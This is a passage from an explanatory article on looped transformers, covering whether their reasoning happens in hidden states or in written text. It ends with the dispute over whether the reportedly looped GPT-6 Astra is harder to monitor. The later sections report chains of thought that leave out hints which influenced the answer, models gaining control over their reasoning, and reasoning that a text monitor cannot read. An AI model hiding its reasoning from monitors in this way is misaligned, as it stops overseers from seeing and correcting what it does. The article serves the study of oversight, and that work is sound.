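The measure, in bits, compares a decoder's predictions with uniform guessing, which scores 0. A confident wrong prediction scores below 0. The decoder always did worse than guessing for people the model had never encountered, so it wasn't supplying the answers itself.

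The choice of decoder mattered here too. In models trained to answer only at the end, their own output layers scored on average between 1 and 94 bits worse than guessing after one pass, while the trained decoder reached as much as 5.3 bits. A fact can therefore be present in a model before its output layer can decode it.

The team also compared looped models with ordinary models of the same width and effective depth. The looped models reached half of their final readable information after 23% to 65% of their depth, depending on how many facts they had stored. The ordinary models reached that point after 81% to 88%. These results all concern recall, whereas reasoning would require the model to use one fact to find the next.

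### Swapping a link in the chain

To test for this, Massoli and colleagues examined one of the small models that Kohli and colleagues had trained to follow chains of facts. As the loop continued, probes could identify the people in a chain in the right order. Sesodia and colleagues had found a similar sequence in models that received all the links in the prompt.

Massoli and colleagues then changed the chain partway through. Suppose one question asks for Ada's teacher's doctor's neighbour and another asks the same about Eva. Once the model has found both teachers, a researcher can copy the part of the state that identifies Eva's teacher into the run about Ada. If the model uses this information, it should then find the neighbour of Eva's teacher's doctor.

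The experiment used ten-link questions and six passes. The table shows how often the final answer followed the inserted person. The control was a random change of the same size.

| Changed at the start of pass | Person replaced | Random change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 94.3% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 20.8% |

A second control copied the state from a question that reached the same person by a different route. The model then kept its original answer more than 99.5% of the time. So the state seems to identify the person regardless of how the model found them, as a general procedure requires. After one more pass, the probes could usually read the next two people in the altered chain and sometimes a third, so a single pass can follow several links.

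This is strong causal evidence that a looped model can carry out a multi-step procedure without writing anything down. Lu and colleagues may have missed such a procedure because they looked only at the last position in the prompt. In Massoli and colleagues' tests, each person could be decoded with probes at the position of the relation that led to them. Decoding with the model's own output layer at the position where it gives its answer rarely revealed anyone in the middle of the chain. However, the small model was trained only on such chains, and all the interventions used a single trained copy of it, so the larger model may work differently.

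### Readable but badly placed

In July 2026 another experiment showed that a model can find an intermediate answer and then fail to use it. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) invented two groups of 500 people and 5,000 facts about each group. The model learned all the facts, but its two-hop training questions were only about the first group. The model had two passes, one for each hop.

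After training, the model answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group but only 8.3% of those about the second. Yet when Fu and colleagues applied the model's output layer after one pass, it gave the correct intermediate person a probability of 1.000 in both groups.

They found that the cause was the direction of the model's state. Each name has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the input. The second pass would work best if it received the embedding of the intermediate person, because the block receives a name in that form when it recalls a single fact. But the cosine between the state and the correct embedding, which would be 1 if they had the same direction, was only 0.33 for the first group and 0.27 for the second.

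A simplified calculation shows how the output layer can read the correct name from a state that points mostly in other directions. Suppose every embedding has length 1, the state has length 100, and the cosine between the state and the correct name's embedding is 0.3. The correct name then scores 30. If the other names score about 0, the correct one is e³⁰, or about 10 trillion, times as likely as any of them, and the output layer only has to find the best match. But the next pass has to work with the whole state, including the part that points in other directions, which has a length of about 95.

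Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without any further training. Between the two passes, they mixed the state with the embedding of the name it favoured most:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding

With α at 0.1, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, accuracy on both groups came close to 100%. The model already had the facts and could combine them, but its first pass produced a result in a form that its second pass couldn't reliably use.

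This qualifies the earlier finding that looped models can combine facts they have only seen separately. Sharing layers makes each fact available on every pass, but it doesn't guarantee that one pass can use the result of the previous one. Kohli and colleagues reserved only 5% of the facts in a single group, whereas here the model had never used anyone in the second group as an intermediate step. The team then built the correction into a new looped design, which learned to answer nearly all questions about both groups. An ordinary model with the same compute and separate layers for each step answered fewer than 20% of the questions about the first group and almost none about the second.

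The same experiment also showed a looped model switching from recalling stored answers to using a second pass to find them. Early in training, the model could answer all its two-hop training questions after one pass, but almost no new ones, so it must have stored the answers. Later, its one-pass accuracy on the training questions fell just as its accuracy on new questions rose. By the end, it answered only 8.8% of the training questions after one pass and all of them after two.

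### One behaviour, several explanations

The result of an intervention can fit more than one account. Changing a helix should alter the answer whether the model adds by rotation or uses a collection of narrow rules that take their information from the helix. To decide between accounts, researchers need an intervention whose expected result differs between them. In the network that adds modulo 113, every circle contributes to every sum, so removing one should affect all sums, whereas removing a narrow rule should mainly affect the sums it covers. Nikankin and colleagues found the more local pattern, which favours narrow rules, although other sums were also affected.

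A mechanism can also go unnoticed because researchers use the wrong tool. Networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a messy mixture of every possible frequency, until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that this was the result of using an analysis designed for addition. The networks were turning multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. To multiply 4 by 5, which are 3⁴ and 3⁵, you add the exponents to get 3⁹, which is the same as 3³, or 6. An analysis suited to multiplication showed that the computation was as orderly as the one for addition. Lu and colleagues' failure to find hidden steps could have a similar cause.

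Networks that learn the same task may use different procedures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. So if a looped model and an ordinary one added in different ways, researchers would have to train several copies of each, with various settings, before attributing the difference to the loop.

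Larger models are harder to explain. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a one-layer network trained on a single task, and they warn that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. Nikankin and colleagues had to define the types of rule themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the model. Their models also read each number up to a limit as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might add quite differently.

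To show that a model has a meta-strategy, researchers would also have to find the same computation at work on different kinds of problem. So far they have found only modest sharing. In Llama3-8B, roughly 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were important for that operation alone, and the rest were also important for at least one of the other three. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix matters to some degree for division, multiplication and modular arithmetic as well as for addition and subtraction. But these tasks are all arithmetic, and using the same representation of numbers for them doesn't show that a model has a general method for solving problems.

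## Does the reasoning happen in hidden states or in written text?

A model asked for (48 + 37) × 6 can reach 510 in several ways. It can add and multiply in its hidden states before it produces a token. It can write "85", read that back as part of its input and multiply. If it has tools, it can send the sum to a calculator or save 85 in a notes file. The answer is the same each time, so a looped model's high score might come from its loops, its text or its tools.

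### Varying the loops and the text separately

A tester can separate the effect of looping from the effect of written reasoning by running one trained model in four conditions, with few or many passes through the loop and with or without written steps. The tester keeps the questions and parameters the same and turns off any tools. In the table, four hypothetical models all score 70% with many passes and written steps, which is the only result a leaderboard would normally show.

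| Few passes, answer only | Many passes, answer only | Few passes, written steps | Many passes, written steps | Source of the success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 22 | 70 | Loops |
| 20 | 22 | 68 | 70 | Text |
| 20 | 68 | 68 | 70 | Either one is enough |
| 20 | 22 | 25 | 70 | Both are needed |

One number helps to tell these patterns apart:

interaction = gain from extra passes with written steps − gain from extra passes without them

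For the last model, this is (70 − 25) − (22 − 20) = 43. A large positive value means that loops and text help more together than separately, perhaps because the model needs several passes to compute each written step. For the third model, it is (70 − 68) − (68 − 20) = −46, so one can replace the other. The first two models have values near zero, so the tester has to look at the separate scores to tell them apart.

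Published GSM8K results nearly fill this table for Geiping and colleagues' model. Its answer-only score rose only from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, while its score with written working rose from 0% with one pass to 34.8% with 32. That looks like the last row, where the model needs both repeated passes and written working. However, the results come from two teams that used different prompts, and a model trained with about 32 passes may write badly after only one, whatever the problem.

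Written steps also give a model more tokens, and the model does additional computation for each one. To check whether the content of the steps matters, the tester can replace them with the same number of meaningless tokens. If accuracy stays high, the model needed the extra computation but not the words.

### Extra loops without extra steps

If accuracy rises with the number of passes even when the model can't write anything, the improvement must come from hidden computation. But that computation may not consist of reasoning steps, since some of Massoli and colleagues' models took more than six passes just to recall a fact.

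Extra passes can also strengthen an answer that the model has already found. Suppose the correct answer scores 2.0 after one pass and a wrong answer scores 2.1. If each further pass adds 0.2 to the correct answer's score, the model answers correctly after the second pass, even though that pass computed no intermediate result.

If the loops carry out reasoning steps, problems with more steps should need more passes, and replacing an intermediate result partway through should change the final answer to match. When Massoli and colleagues swapped one person for another partway through a small model's computation, the answer did change to match, but nobody has run this test on a large looped model solving ordinary maths problems.

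### Does written reasoning describe the computation?

A chain of thought can help a model reach its answer and still leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

In 2025 Anthropic used hints to test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the prompt includes a hint suggesting C. The hint must have influenced the answer, so a faithful chain of thought should mention it. When the models used such hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

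These rates show that written reasoning often left out a cause of the answer. The written steps may still have been useful, since a model could follow a hint on one question and depend on its written calculations on another. Many multiple-choice questions also need little working, but when a problem is too hard to solve without writing, the model has to put more of the relevant computation into its text.

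*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought usually reveal more about what a model is doing, and that reading a model's chain of thought catches more misbehaviour than looking at its actions alone. It describes the leading models as generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

Training can also make the text more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. If an answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and reading the chain of thought settles which, the text provides one bit of information. The method made three models easier to monitor after earlier training had made their reasoning less revealing. But text can predict an answer without explaining it. A chain of thought that opened with "yes" and gave no reasons would also provide the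 full bit.

### Do later passes revise the answer?

Ouro produces a readable answer after every pass, so researchers can check whether its answer changes during the hidden computation. Zhu and colleagues asked it whether pairs of questions meant the same thing and found that its answers often changed between passes. In an ordinary Qwen3 model, by contrast, a probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Ouro's hidden updates are more faithful to its final output than written chains of thought are.

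The changes show that the later passes affect the answer. But on yes-or-no questions, two sets of random answers would disagree about half the time, so disagreement between passes isn't in itself a sign of reasoning. The larger base model's 23-point gain on MMLU between the first pass and the fourth is better evidence that the changes are useful, because at least 23 in every 100 answers must have changed from wrong to right.

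But those corrections could come from slow recall as well as from reasoning. Ouro's training also graded the prediction after every pass, weighted by how likely the exit gate was to stop there. This encourages the model to make its best guess at the final answer each time. For (48 + 37) × 6, it would push the first pass towards guessing 510 rather than reporting the intermediate sum, 85. The guesses can therefore improve and be faithful to the final answer without revealing the steps that led to it.

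### Vectors in place of words

Another approach replaces written steps with vectors (lists of numbers) that the model feeds back into itself. In a method called Coconut, the model produces these "continuous thoughts" one after another. Training scores only the final answer, so the first vector doesn't have to represent 85.

In 2025, researchers found that disturbing Coconut's vectors hardly changed its answers, whereas disturbing the written steps of an ordinary chain of thought had a much larger effect on the answers. Coconut also relied on accidental cues in the test data. The researchers concluded that the vectors acted as placeholders instead of carrying out a chain of reasoning.

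This is good evidence against reading each vector as a step, but resistance to random disturbance isn't decisive, since some looped models recover because they receive the input again on every pass. Swapping in the vector for a different intermediate result would be a better test, because we would know in advance what the new answer should be.

### Hidden steps that researchers can read

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) trained hidden steps to match written ones. Its method, LOTUS, places 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, each corresponding to one step of a written solution. The model runs over all the blocks six times, then produces its answer from the resulting states.

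During training, the model's output layer also reads the final state at each blank position, and the program compares the result with the token at that place in the written solution. The training objective is:

total loss = loss on the answer + weight × loss on the hidden steps

The program uses this comparison only in training. When the model answers a new question, it never turns its hidden steps into text.

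Fan and colleagues tested several versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 38.3 |
| Hidden steps, trained only on final answers | 63.3 |
| Hidden steps, trained to match written steps | 70.0 |
| Written steps | 71.5 |

The model performed nearly as well with hidden steps as with written ones, and it completed the hidden steps 2.5 times as fast. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of short equations, the two versions performed equally well and the hidden one was 6.9 times as fast.

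Most of the improvement didn't depend on readable steps. Loops and blank positions raised accuracy by 25 points when training graded only the answer, and training the model to match the written steps added another 6.7 points. A model can therefore do a lot of useful hidden computation even when nothing in its training makes that computation readable.

In the matched version, the output layer's first choice was the correct token of the written solution 70.9% of the time, and its top five included that token 85.8% of the time. This is a high rate for hidden states, but if errors were independent, a ten-token step would be entirely correct only about 3% of the time.

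The states also contained parts of solutions that differed from the reference. For example, someone could calculate 3 × 4 + 3 × 5 by adding 12 and 15, or by adding 4 and 5 and multiplying 9 by 3. Fan and colleagues found that numbers from valid alternative solutions received more probability than random numbers, though much less than numbers from the reference solution. This suggests that the model wasn't only reproducing one memorised solution. However, it is evidence only of what the states contain, and researchers would need to change a hidden step to show that the answer depends on it.

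### What the number of loops changed

Fan and colleagues also varied the number of loops, by training separate models with different loop counts and by stopping the six-loop model early.

| Loops | Model trained for this number | Six-loop model, stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 68.7 |
| 6 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

When both were run with two loops, the model trained with six loops scored 25 points higher than the model trained with two. Both did the same amount of computation when answering, so the difference must come from what they learned in training. The four-condition test should therefore use one set of parameters, because comparing separately trained models mixes the benefit of looping during training with the benefit of looping when answering.

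The stopped model's accuracy rose from 22.7% with one loop to 70.0% with six, then fell slightly to 69.3% with seven. Since the model wrote no steps, hidden computation must explain the rise. It is less clear whether each loop completed a step. Nearly all GSM8K solutions have six steps or fewer, so one test would be to group the questions by number of steps and check whether two-step problems need fewer loops than five-step ones.

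Working space also mattered, since a separately trained model with only one blank position per step instead of 25 scored 49.7%. All these models learned from 385,000 examples with solutions, so the results show what this kind of training can produce but are little evidence of what a looped model would learn from standard data.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These questions may also apply to a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, two days before its release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development, that Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping.

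Safety researchers were alarmed because they use written reasoning to monitor models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had called this kind of monitoring an imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. If a model can do more work between written tokens, a monitor that reads the text may see less of that work.

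"Neuralese" is reasoning that a model carries out in a form people can't read. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and add many more loops.

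Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra used loops. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the use of loops to keep the reasoning legible.

The reply reassured some critics. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the forecaster Thomas Larsen, who had called the report "very bad if true" but now described the change as a minor increase in depth. Neel Nanda, whose team explained how a small network adds by rotation, was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he feared a gradual move to many more loops.

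### What twice the depth would mean

Pachocki's figure limits how much computation the model can do in sequence before it produces a token, but it doesn't show how many loops there are. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it had 100, Astra could have an effective depth of up to 200. It might have 200 separate layers, 100 layers that run twice or 50 that run four times. These designs would have the same depth but very different numbers of parameters, so we can't tell from the figure whether Astra had the shortage of storage that might favour general procedures.

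Doubling the depth can also more than double what a model can do on some problems. In Merrill and Sabharwal's route-finding method, going from seven passes to 14 extends the longest route from 128 links to 16,384, given enough working space. But when each step has to wait for the one before, doubling the depth allows only about twice as many steps.

A written chain of thought can extend the computation much further than doubling the model's depth can. If a model writes 1,000 tokens, it can use its full depth 1,000 times in sequence. A model with twice the depth would therefore still depend heavily on text for long reasoning, even if it can do short calculations in its hidden states without writing them out.

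### Did looping make Astra harder to monitor?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but reports no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. The reason Astra is harder to monitor is disputed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models solved competition maths problems without any written reasoning. The institute measured a problem's length by the time people take to solve it, and estimated the length at which each model's success rate fell to half. This was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

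The institute warned that contamination, meaning test problems that appeared in the training data, might have inflated Astra's result. This test is especially vulnerable to contamination because a model can recall a solution without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general progress alone would have produced a figure of 5 to 9 minutes, and suggests that something else, possibly looping, also contributed. However, the estimate is extrapolated from a trend and doesn't rest on a comparison with a similar model without loops.

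Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI and the first author of the 2025 paper on monitoring, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) treats it as an open question whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought. According to Sify, he considers the link much weaker than some headlines suggest.

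Fewer written tokens alone don't show that the missing reasoning moved into hidden states. A better model may need fewer attempts, or write the same steps in fewer words. For the opening sum, "85, 510" records the same intermediate result as a full paragraph. The UK institute found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessor, though people could generally still understand it.

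### What OpenAI has published since

Three days after the release, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave several reasons why chains of thought were becoming less reliable for monitoring. Models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use, and have become better at controlling their reasoning. Better training on next-token prediction also lets them do more without writing anything down.

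In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supported the last reason with experiments. Models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) were also better at reasoning without written steps. Some architectural changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The authors, who include Pachocki, expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

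These findings partly support both sides. Better prediction can increase hidden reasoning without any loops, as OpenAI's researchers argued in September, but architecture can add to it, as their critics feared. The findings are too general to show how much looping contributed to Astra's score.

Pachocki had promised more details of Astra's architecture, but the system card's description of the model's training mentions only varied data and reinforcement learning. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" looped, citing The Information. In the post, draganover asks every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their ability to reason without writing.

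### What can outsiders infer about a closed model?

An outsider who can turn off a model's written reasoning can test for hidden computation. If the model correctly adds long lists of random numbers without writing any intermediate steps, it must be working out the sums internally. This sets a minimum on how much internal computation it does, but the minimum may be low, since adding 1,000 numbers in pairs takes only about ten rounds.

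Such a test can't show whether those rounds used separate layers or one repeated block. Response times don't help much, because they also depend on the hardware and on how many requests the company processes together. Measuring what the loops contribute requires running the same parameters with different numbers of passes, and only the developer can do that with a closed model.

Even the simpler test is difficult to run on Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI doesn't offer the mode without reasoning to the public. Users also see summaries instead of the full chain of thought, and the UK institute found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in some long tests. When a summary is short or missing, an outsider can't tell whether the model wrote little reasoning or OpenAI showed only a little of it.

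Regulators may learn more, because the European Union's code of practice calls for developers to report to its AI Office on how well others can monitor their models. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the 2025 paper on monitoring, which Pachocki co-wrote, had recommended that developers measure and report this.
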